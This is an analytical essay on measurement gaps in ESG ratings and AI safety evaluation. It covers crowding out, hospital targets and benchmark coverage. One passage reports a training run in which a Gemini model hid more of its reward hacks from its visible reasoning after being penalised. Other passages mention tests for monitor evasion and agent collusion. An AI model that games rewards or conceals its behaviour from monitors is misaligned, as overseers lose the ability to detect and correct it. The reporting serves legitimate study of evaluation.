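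KLD's marks were also a worse guide to a company's emissions than the public record of its past emissions. Together with company size and industry, the 14 marks explained about 74.5% of the variation in emissions. Past emissions, together with size and industry, explained 83.1%, and adding KLD's marks raised this only to 83.2%.

This result complicates the claim that raters favor what is easy to measure. The release data were free, numerical and already collected by the government, yet KLD reduced them to a yes or a no. It flagged 81% of the companies in the top 3% for total emissions, but only 53% of those in the top 3% for emissions relative to sales, a figure that is easy to calculate. At least in this case, the rater made poor use of outcome data that were easy to get.

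### Company size and missing data

Most outcomes have no public database, so raters depend on what companies choose to publish. That favors companies with the staff to publish a lot. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2019) studied ratings from ASSET4, which later became Refinitiv's ESG data, using its 157 active indicators. Scores rose with a company's size, its resources for providing ESG data and how much of its data was available.

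Refinitiv itself treated large companies' higher ESG scores as a bias, although a correlation with size cannot rule out that large companies behave better. Refinitiv said it had minimized the bias, but Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023), in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, found that it remained when they measured size by employees, assets, market value and revenue. According to Mirova's summary of the study, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, the bias had grown since 2019. *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) also found that larger companies scored higher in a sample of 4,525 from the United States.

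A company's score can depend on how the rater fills gaps in the data. Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Ratings*, report that when a company has not published a figure, MSCI appears to assume the industry average, while FTSE assumes the worst. If two manufacturers had the same excellent safety record but only one published it, the other would get the bottom score for safety under FTSE's rule and an average score under MSCI's. If both records were terrible, the company that did not publish would score higher than the other under MSCI's rule and no lower under FTSE's.

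FTSE's rule rewards disclosure, as intended, but it penalizes a small company that can't afford to collect the data as heavily as one with something to hide. MSCI's rule penalizes small companies less, but it also lets bad performers hide their results. Under either rule, the safety score does not reflect how many people were hurt.

*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites earlier research in which companies disclosed negative environmental information as well as positive. A long report may therefore include bad news, so its length is weak evidence of either greenwashing or clean operations.

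### Harm to whole systems

Carbon emissions are measured in tonnes, and a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever a company emits it. A score for one company is poorly suited to many other kinds of environmental harm, because their severity depends on where they occur, what other companies are doing nearby and how much damage the area has already suffered.

One problem is that raters often compare companies with each other instead of with an environmental limit. An opinion article in Eco-Business, *Sustainability reporting tools must bridge impacts of local businesses and Earth's limits*, gives the example of listed companies in Vietnam, which must report their water use. Raters often turn this into an intensity figure, such as water per unit of output, and compare it with competitors' figures. Suppose every factory on a river cuts its water use per unit by 10% and doubles its production.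 Each factory is more efficient, but together they use 80% more water. *Sweet Spots or Dark Corners?* (Crona and Sundström, 2023) calls this the difference between relative and absolute sustainability.

Crona, Parlato and colleagues (2023), in *Going beyond carbon*, tested a score meant to capture absolute impact. For each mine, smelter or other site, they calculated:

Impact = (emissions × carbon coefficient) + (water use × local water coefficient) + (land use × local land coefficient)

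The carbon coefficient is the same everywhere, but the other two depend on the region and its natural vegetation. Clearing tropical forest, for example, affects rainfall and carbon storage differently from clearing grassland. The researchers derived the coefficients from simulations of how climate, water and vegetation affect one another. They scaled the results to planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much pressure the Earth's natural systems can safely bear, and gave more weight to pressure on regions already in a poor state.

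The score was applied to ten of the world's largest mining companies. Carbon was the largest part of the impact at 51% of the mines, and land use was the largest at another 40%. Some mines with moderate or low carbon emissions per dollar of revenue were among those with the highest total impact per dollar. An investor who ranked mines by carbon intensity, a common practice, would have missed them.

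The formula needs only each site's location, emissions, water use and land use. Most companies publish company-wide totals, which don't show location. Crona and colleagues chose mining partly because it is one of the few industries that have begun to report by site, but they still had to estimate many of the figures. In a Stockholm Resilience Centre (2024) article about the work, Crona says that such reporting "is not a norm yet".

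Even with perfect site data, the score would leave out much of the damage to biodiversity. Crona and colleagues warn that it cannot replace local assessments of pollution, invasive species or the loss of wildlife, which may matter greatly in one valley without any immediate global effect. The score also left out 16 mines on "bare land", such as deserts and mountains, because the vegetation model cannot represent the fragile ecosystems there.

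Environmental harm is also hard to attribute to a company when it happens in the supply chain. A supermarket's suppliers may buy from farms that clear forest. To score the supermarket properly, a rater would have to trace its beef and soy back to particular fields, a problem Crona and colleagues leave unsolved. Carbon accounting divides emissions into scope 1 (a company's own), scope 2 (from the electricity and heat it buys) and scope 3 (everything else it causes indirectly, including through its suppliers). The same tonne of carbon can be one company's scope 1 and several other companies' scope 3, so adding up company totals would count it several times. But if raters ignored scope 3, a company could improve its score by buying in what it used to make.

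In *The Anthropocene reality of financial risk*, Crona, Folke and Galaz (2021) use the term "aggravation risk" for danger that investments help to create and that later harms the same industry or others. One example is the clearing of the Amazon by soy and beef producers. The forest generates much of its own rain, so clearing part of it weakens the rest. Eventually the region may become too dry for the farming that replaced the forest, and rainfall may change in other parts of the world. The damage is delayed and no single farm causes it, so it is a diffuse risk in the sense used for AI.

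A company that clears forest may look fairly safe to an investor. If it doesn't sell to the public, it has little reputation to lose, and where enforcement is weak, it is unlikely to pay a fine. A consumer brand with one pollution incident could look riskier, even though it has done less damage to the planet.

To see whether ESG scores reflect deforestation, Crona, Folke and Galaz compared Refinitiv's environmental scores for 143 companies with their scores from Forest 500, which assesses how well companies deal with deforestation in their supply chains. The correlation was 0.42, and some companies with poor Forest 500 scores had among the highest environmental scores. They conclude that ESG scores capture deforestation risk badly. But 0.42 is a moderate positive correlation, not far below 0.53, the average correlation between ESG raters' environmental scores. Forest 500 also doesn't measure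 how many hectares were cleared, so the comparison contains no direct measure of the harm.

### The raters' reply

A good answer to most of this criticism is that MSCI and Sustainalytics ratings measure risk to the company and were never meant to measure harm to the world. Sustainalytics describes its rating as "the degree to which a company's economic value is at risk" from ESG factors. MSCI did not dispute a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article which said that its ratings gauge the potential effect of the world on a company and its shareholders. Larcker and colleagues write that most raters take this view, while most individual investors probably have a company's effect on the world in mind.

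A company's financial risk can fall while the harm it does to others grows. Suppose a bottling plant pumps groundwater in a dry region. The company risks its wells running dry and production stopping, and it harms the surrounding farms by taking their water. If it drills deeper wells, it lowers its own risk but takes more water from the farms, and a rater of financial risk could correctly raise the plant's score.

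Giving companies credit for policies also makes more sense on this view, because a company with a serious plan to cut emissions may be better prepared for a carbon tax than its present emissions suggest. *Triangulating environmental performance* (Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch, 2013) provides some support for this. It analyzed environmental ratings from three leading raters and found that two separate factors, the companies' processes and their outcomes, explained 80% of the variation in the data. Financial performance was associated with processes but not with outcomes. This doesn't show that good processes raise profits, since profitable companies may have more money to spend on environmental management. Still, an investor interested only in returns would have some reason to prefer a rating that measures processes.

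Some raters can't use this defense. Larcker and colleagues note that ISS, another large rater, claims to measure environmental or social impact, and Refinitiv claims to measure transparency and commitment to ESG.

### Findings that survive the reply

The reply answers much of the complaint about planetary limits. A rating of a soy trader's financial risk can leave out effects on another continent's rainfall without being defective, just as a credit rating can. The harm is still left out, but the mistake is using the rating to measure harm. Many people make that mistake, and the industry has not always discouraged it. MSCI's chief executive said that ordinary investors "for sure don't understand" what its ratings measure, while MSCI talked about a better world in its marketing.

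Dobrick and colleagues' finding of a bias toward large companies holds only in part. If Refinitiv measures transparency, companies that publish more should score higher. But Refinitiv said that it had minimized the advantage of size, and the finding still contradicts that claim.

KLD's concerns predicted companies' fines, but its strengths did not. Fines are a weaker test of a rater than they seem, however, because penalties in Chatterji and colleagues' data averaged only about $2,040 a year, too little to matter to a large company. Past emissions also predicted future emissions better than the ratings did, which is a more serious problem, at least for anyone who bought the ratings to find out which companies pollute.

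Bams and van der Kroft found no clear effect of companies' actual carbon emissions on MSCI's ratings. This is the hardest result for the financial raters to explain, because emissions expose a company to carbon taxes and regulation, and MSCI lists a company's contribution to climate change through its emissions among its environmental topics. Their broader result, that ratings follow aspirations more than performance, also held within individual industries and regions. A company's policies might still predict its carbon costs better than its present emissions do, but they did not test this.

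It is still unclear whether ratings give policies too much weight. Bams and van der Kroft found that aspirations predicted better performance when they looked back as far as 15 years, while Chatterji and colleagues found that strengths predicted nothing over about two years. The studies cover different raters and periods, and both results could be right if good policies take a decade to have an effect.

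Some investors need to know about harm even if they care only about money. A large pension fund owns shares in nearly every industry, so selling one company's shares doesn't protect it from the damage that company does to the others. Crona, Folke and Galaz argue that such investors should count aggravation risk. Their argument gives pension funds a good reason to want a measure of harm, but it doesn't show that a rating of one company's own risk is wrong, because most of the cost of the harm may fall on other companies.

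Ease of measurement may also have influenced what the raters chose to measure. Early versions of ESG were meant to assess companies' total effects on the world. According to the history that Crona and colleagues cite in their 2021 article, the major raters came to favor financial risk after 2004, partly because it suited investors and did not force them to think about more complicated kinds of harm, and partly because it was easier to apply to large numbers of companies.

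## How can scoring one kind of safety work reduce the other kinds?

Rewarding scored work can reduce unscored work, an effect called crowding out. Economists studied this effect, mostly in relation to pay, long before anyone graded AI companies. The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

Some school reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores, and expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill students in the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because the same bonus can make teachers work harder and also change what they work on.

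### The multitask model

In the simplest version of the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. (Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent, a term unrelated to AI agents.) For example, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking. The employer sees only a test result, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck with variance σ². The teacher's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each extra point.

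The teacher chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

C is the teacher's personal cost of effort. The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, and it rises with r, the teacher's dislike of risk. The teacher gets no pay for t₂ in this formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the teacher will do some of it anyway, since people often enjoy their work up to a point.

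If the employer raises α, the teacher puts more effort into basic skills (t₁). The effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other. When both tasks take time from the same working day, C₁₂ is positive and the teacher cuts back on t₂. Each extra unit of t₁ displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂, where C₂₂ measures how quickly further effort on t₂ gets harder as t₂ rises.

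As long as the teacher does some of both tasks, the best reward for the employer to offer is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer values a little more effort on each task. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra basic skills minus the value of the teaching they displace. The denominator reduces the reward when the test is noisy or the teacher dislikes risk.

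Suppose a unit of higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as a unit of basic skills, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.6 units of higher-order thinking. Each extra unit of basic skills then adds 1 unit of value but loses 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The employer should therefore offer no reward for test scores, even though basic skills are valuable and even if the test measures them perfectly.

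Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the bonus would be easy to write into a contract. A homeowner can't measure a builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, even a small bonus for speed would lead him to drop everything else, so the homeowner does better with a fixed fee. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and the client can check its quality.

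### A safety team with 100 hours

The builder is an extreme case, since most people who work on safety presumably care about the results. In a less extreme, invented example, a safety team has 100 hours to divide between scored work (t₁) and unscored work (t₂). It values each at the square root of the hours, because the first few hours find the most obvious problems and later ones find less. It also gets a bonus of k times the square root of t₁, which could stand for money, praise or new customers. The team therefore maximizes:

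(1 + k)√t₁ + √t₂, where t₁ + t₂ = 100

One more hour of scored work adds about (1 + k)/(2√t₁), and one more hour of unscored work adds about 1/(2√t₂). If the first number were larger, the team would gain by moving an hour to scored work, and if the second were larger, it would gain by moving one back. At the best split the two are equal, which gives:

t₁/t₂ = (1 + k)²

| Bonus (k) | Scored hours | Unscored hours | Scored output (√t₁) | Unscored output (√t₂) | Total output |
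|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 12.65 |

When k is 1, scored output rises by 26%, which is the only change a reader of the scorecard would see. Unscored output falls by 37% and total output by 5%.

The total counts both kinds of output equally, as the team did before the bonus. If the scored work is worth twice as much to the public, 80/20 is the split the public would want, and the bonus corrects a mistake. So crowding out does harm only when the lost work was worth more than the scored work that replaced it.

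### When crowding out fails

A weak incentive has little effect in this example. If k is 0.1, the split is about 55/45 and total output falls by roughly 0.1%. The safety team values both kinds of work, so it shifts its hours gradually as the incentive grows, whereas the builder would have dropped the unmeasured work for a bonus of any size.

A larger budget can also prevent crowding out. With k at 1, the team gives a fifth of its hours to unscored work, so a budget of 250 hours would keep that work at 50. The team would choose exactly this budget if it could buy hours at a constant price and had originally bought 100 because that was the best amount. It would add 150 hours of scored work, so the unscored share would fall from a half to a fifth even though the hours of unscored work stayed the same.

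In other cases, doing one task makes the other easier. Software that a team builds to record jailbreak attempts might also help it study how users change over several years. In the multitask model, C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. But if total hours are fixed, the help has to be large to make up for the time taken from unscored work. If a team moves from an even split of 100 hours to 80/20, the 20 unscored hours would have to be two and a half times as productive to achieve what 50 did.

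An employer can also give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if two people divide many tasks and one works more than the other, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to the one who works more and the rest to the other. The employer can then reward the measured work strongly without drawing effort away from the unmeasured work. In the safety example, k would not affect a second team with its own 50 hours for unscored work. Whoever sets the two teams' budgets would still be tempted to favor the scored work.

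### Hospital targets in England

The English health service provides unusually good evidence because England attached strong incentives to a few measurements, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the star ratings that England introduced in 2001. Each health service organization received a single published score based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which were "key". Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal.

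Waiting times fell. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. In April to June 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were using the service. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a first planned hospital admission. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where reported waiting times had not generally improved.

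The strength of the incentive matters, as ambulance response times show. From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some services did so for only about 40%. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service met the eight-minute limit for nearly 70%.

Some of these gains came at the expense of other patients. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Hospital incident forms show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Follow-up care was crowded out in the model's sense, even though the measurement could have been perfectly accurate, since new patients did get appointments sooner.

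Emergency departments responded in several ways at once. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff while the government measured waiting times, which is a temporary increase in the budget. They also reported that hospitals cancelled operations scheduled for that period, which is crowding out. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target for getting patients into beds.

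Investigators found evidence that staff at a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the improvement is unknown because nobody audited the figures systematically.

If two patient surveys are comparable, they suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. The share of patients who said that an emergency department had seen them within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05, 96%, was far too high.

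The overall harm to unscored care is harder to estimate. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. The stars were therefore a poor guide to intensive care, but the study doesn't show that they made it worse. The eye patients are much better evidence of crowding out, because the hospital took away their appointments to meet the target.

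### Goodhart's law and Google's reasoning penalty

The altered ambulance times illustrate a different problem, Goodhart's law. According to Bevan and Hood, the economist Charles Goodhart stated it after the British government tried and failed to control inflation with targets for the money supply. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, because those who produce the data change their behavior. A recorded response time of under eight minutes was a good sign of a fast ambulance until managers' jobs depended on it. Crowding out can happen even when the measurement stays reliable, although one target can cause both problems.

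Google had a similar experience with the reasoning an AI model writes while working towards an answer. Developers read this reasoning partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning.

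Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the training was working.

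Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first one. The size of the effect and how far it applies to other models are less certain, because the first run was small and was not part of training any released model. Even at the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

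The result shows that a measured sign (talk of shortcuts) can stop tracking what it was supposed to measure (shortcuts). It does not show a company moving staff from one kind of safety work to another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) connects the two subjects in theory by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. But it treats the AI model as the worker and the developer as the employer, so it too is about what training does to models.

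### Evidence from AI companies

There seems to be no direct evidence that a safety scorecard has led an AI company to cut its unscored safety work.

The changes that people attribute to scorecards mostly concern disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of improvement. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success. Also, publishing a policy may take very little time away from research.

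Other evidence suggests that the index is a weak incentive. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the index's reviewers said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds. Safety frameworks are one of the areas the index grades. If a company lets its record slip in a graded area, the grade probably doesn't draw much effort away from ungraded areas either. In the example's terms, k would be close to zero. However, the companies might have weakened their commitments even more without the index, and nobody can observe that.

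A decline in unscored work wouldn't prove that scoring caused it. Developers have reported less about their models' environmental effects, for instance, but they may have done so to protect commercial secrets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their models fell in 2025 after rising the year before, so the decline was not limited to one neglected subject. The same report describes research in which making a model better at protecting privacy made it less fair, and making it safer made it less accurate. Hiring more staff would not necessarily remove these trade-offs, because they occur within the model.

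Bevan and Hood could compare England with countries that had no star ratings. The winter 2025 index graded eight major companies at once, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies to compare them with. A publisher could create a comparison group by introducing a new indicator for some companies a year before the others, but researchers would still need to see how the companies assigned their staff.

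Crowding out at AI companies is therefore an inference from economic theory and from cases such as the English hospitals. It is more plausible that the tests in a company's own safety framework would cause it than that an outside grade would, because the test results can affect whether the company releases a model. When a release date is close and few specialists are available, managers may have to take people off long-term studies to finish the required tests. The long-term work need not shrink if they can hire enough people for both, or if the tests and the studies use the same tools.

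## Which risks do AI benchmarks and developers' reports leave out?

Coverage is easier to check than crowding out, because a researcher can list the risks that matter and count the tests for each one. But the count can't show that a harm is untested if the list omits it, and the ESG raters' categories have the same limitation.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an early account of what evaluations were missing, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues sorted evaluations into three layers. Capability evaluations examine what a model produces, human-interaction evaluations examine what happens to the people who use it, and systemic evaluations examine its effects on society, the economy or the environment. For misinformation, this could mean checking whether a model writes false claims, whether readers believe them, and whether people come to trust the news less.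 Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations belonged to the capability layer. Later researchers have made more detailed counts, but mostly within that same layer.

### General-knowledge benchmarks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioral tendencies) listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to label by hand, so experts labeled 597 of them with any capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then chose a language model whose labels were similar to the experts', Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

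On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested whether a model hallucinates, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact. Another common subject was unreliable performance, at 31.2%, and one question could count toward both. (Prandi and colleagues call these shares of the questions relevant to the code, but the counts they publish produce these figures only as shares of all questions.)

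Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Autonomy had five questions, cyberattacks had 31, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 17.

These numbers are weaker evidence about safety testing than they seem, because four of the six benchmarks are not safety tests. MMLU, which supplied 59% of the questions, tests general knowledge in subjects such as history and chemistry, so it would not be expected to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Three others test common sense, difficult reasoning and expert academic knowledge. Only BBQ, which tests for bias, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, were designed to measure a harmful kind of failure.

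Prandi and colleagues picked five of the six benchmarks because developers often cite them, and added the academic exam to see whether a newer benchmark did better. They left out developers' specialized tests and SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey of company documents lists the SecureBio tests as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that outside groups run specialized, often confidential evaluations for developers, but argue that a regulator could not rely on these because they were not part of any standardized system of public accountability.

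The number of questions is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a benchmark tests for something. MMLU contributed 88,648 of the questions on hallucination, because any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which Prandi and colleagues consider a much more rigorous test, contributed 738. The labeling model classified 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam, as testing for hallucination and exactly 1,852 as testing for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It probably gave both labels to the same questions, and an academic exam seems unlikely to reveal such a tendency.

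Coverage of manipulation is more clearly inflated. When the researchers grouped the categories into four broad risks, 88.2% of all questions appeared to bear on harmful manipulation, but almost all of these concerned hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Most of the categories that the benchmarks have no questions about would leave a local trace. An assessor can give one model a task and see whether it evades monitoring or automates AI research. Collusion takes several models, but they can run in the same laboratory. The code's list of capabilities and propensities has no category for the loss of human skills or the concentration of power, so Prandi and colleagues could not have found that benchmarks omit them. They found that popular benchmarks neglect some extreme risks, which is different from neglecting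 diffuse ones. They also write that the emphasis on hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out" other evaluation, but a count of questions is no evidence of that.

### Benchmarks designed for safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is a better guide to safety testing, since all 210 benchmarks in the review were meant to assess safety. The reviewers sorted them by how well people already understood the risk:

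- **Known risks with known triggers:** 170 benchmarks tested for these.
- **New examples of known risks:** 33 searched for them, for instance by automatically generating fresh jailbreaks.
- **Known technical problems that safety testers had mostly ignored:** five tested for these. One such problem is poor performance on data unlike the training data.
- **Failures that nobody had predicted:** two could reveal these. One of the two has several models interact, which can expose herding, where the models follow one another's choices.

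These categories don't separate local risks from diffuse ones. Concentration of power is a diffuse risk that people have worried about for years, and a completely unexpected failure could be local, occurring in a single reply. The figure of 170 therefore shows that benchmark designers mostly look for what they already expect, but not that they ignore diffuse harms.

The same review also found that in 143 of the 210 benchmarks, the tester sends one message and scores one reply. Such a test cannot detect a harm that builds up over a conversation, let alone over several months. The other 67 may not be much better at detecting slow harms, since a scripted ten-turn conversation may be over in a minute. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements, but single-reply tests would still be the majority even if a good many benchmarks had been miscoded.

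Many of the benchmarks also leave out how much a failure matters. The reviewers found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on a pass-fail rate, which counts an insult and instructions for a weapon equally, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

Even when a benchmark covers a risk, its score also leaves out the number of people affected. To illustrate this, the reviewers built a small benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the reviewers estimated that teenagers have about 46,200 such conversations a month with the OpenAI model and 2,300 with the Anthropic one, because many more of them use ChatGPT. If the models did as well in real use as on the benchmark, OpenAI's would give about 20 times as many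 poor replies. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about how often teenagers ask chatbots for help, so the exact ratio means little.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. Many of them are probably also among the 210, so the two totals can't be added. English is the only language in 165 of the 195, so a developer could report good results on most of the available tests for a model that is unsafe in Hindi. Most of these benchmarks therefore leave out speakers of other languages, whatever the type of harm. Solanke also classified the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, so some risks may have a benchmark that nobody maintains.

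Only seven of the 195 benchmarks qualified as popular. According to Solanke, the most visible benchmarks cluster around "historically tractable or canonical risks", while newer or more specialized ones cover several risks that are critical in actual use. This is close to the claim that assessors favor what is easy to measure. However, Solanke's observation is an informed impression, because the paper contains no count of benchmarks by type of risk.

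### Developers' reports on social impacts

Developers decide which test results to publish, so their reports can omit risks that the benchmarks cover. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on how thoroughly it covered each of seven social impacts. A 0 meant no mention, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly.

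Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This comparison exaggerates how much more detail outsiders give, because developers got a zero for every impact they did not mention, while outsiders were scored only on the impacts they had chosen to study. An academic paper on bias, for example, was not marked down for ignoring privacy. The developers' release reports mentioned an impact in only about a third of the possible cases, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts their average in those cases at about 1.7. Developers do give less detail than outsiders, but much of the gap comes from the impacts they did not mention.

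The 0.77 also includes developers' later reports, which were more detailed. At release, companies' reports averaged 0.56. Google's reports averaged 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, while xAI's reports on three models scored zero for every impact.

| Social impact | Release reports that mention it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
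| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 8% | 0 |

About half of the outsiders' 2,719 results concern sensitive content, which a tester can usually find by reading one reply. By contrast, Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of how the workers who label training data and filter disturbing material are treated, and only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned it. Prompting a model will not reveal what a contractor in another country pays its staff.

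Outside evaluators also focus on popular models, mostly American and Chinese ones, so some developers get almost no scrutiny from anyone. Release reports for three models from the Chinese company iFLYTEK scored zero throughout, and Reuel and colleagues found only three outside results for the company's models.

The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell sharply, from about 1.7 for sampled models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. The later sample includes more developers, some of whom may never have reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline across successive models from the same developer. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

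The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Interviewees also said that reporting was difficult because the effect of using electricity depends on where the data center is, which some computing providers won't disclose. Another interviewee said that, in the current political climate, their company downplayed bias. Ten interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are.

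These scores measure only what developers publish, and a company may run tests it doesn't disclose. They also measure how detailed a report is rather than how good the test is. A company could get full marks for carefully reporting its BBQ results, even if those results mostly reflect the model's ability to reason. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations that developers ran jointly with groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because these concern other subjects, such as biosecurity.

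Reuel and colleagues also deliberately excluded nearly all the diffuse risks. The seven impacts come from a longer classification that includes effects on people and society, such as inequality, loss of trust and the concentration of authority. Even environmental impact, the most diffuse of the seven, has a good local proxy in the electricity that a model uses. The study left out the effects on people and society because they depend on how people use a model after its release, and it was meant to judge developers on matters within their control. That is a fair basis for a score, but it means that the largest study of social-impact reporting has no data on whether developers report such effects, so a low score for privacy is not evidence that companies ignore inequality.

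### System cards in late 2026

The studies of the six benchmarks and of developers' reports both date from 2025, and at least the largest companies now publish more about some of the missing risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has about one page on hallucinations, while about 50 of its first 70 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can detect when it does not). About 12 of those 50 pages concern attempts to evade a monitor, and two concern unintended communication between agents. The card also includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organization Apollo Research.

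OpenAI also tested GPT-6.2 for self-improvement, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on automated AI research. These tests and the evaluations above cover several subjects on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions in six popular benchmarks. Their finding was accurate for those benchmarks, but leading developers do test for some of the risks those benchmarks omit.

The cards contain less on diffuse risks. A few tests come close:

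- **Mental health:** OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in mental-health conversations with simulated users, who may reveal problems that a single question would miss. The simulation can't show what happens to a real person who confides in a chatbot every night for a year.
- **Agents affecting each other:** The tests of communication between agents address failures that no single agent causes. The agents still leave messages that an assessor can read.
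- **Influence campaigns:** In a commentary on Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on malicious influence campaigns. The harm from such a campaign would be spread over thousands of readers, but the model's help would appear in a single agent run.
- **Political opinion:** Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 for political even-handedness is a proxy for one way in which a widely used model could shift public opinion, but an even-handed model could still make everyone's information more uniform.

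All four examine the part of a diffuse risk that leaves a local trace, but none covers the systemic layer that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2023.

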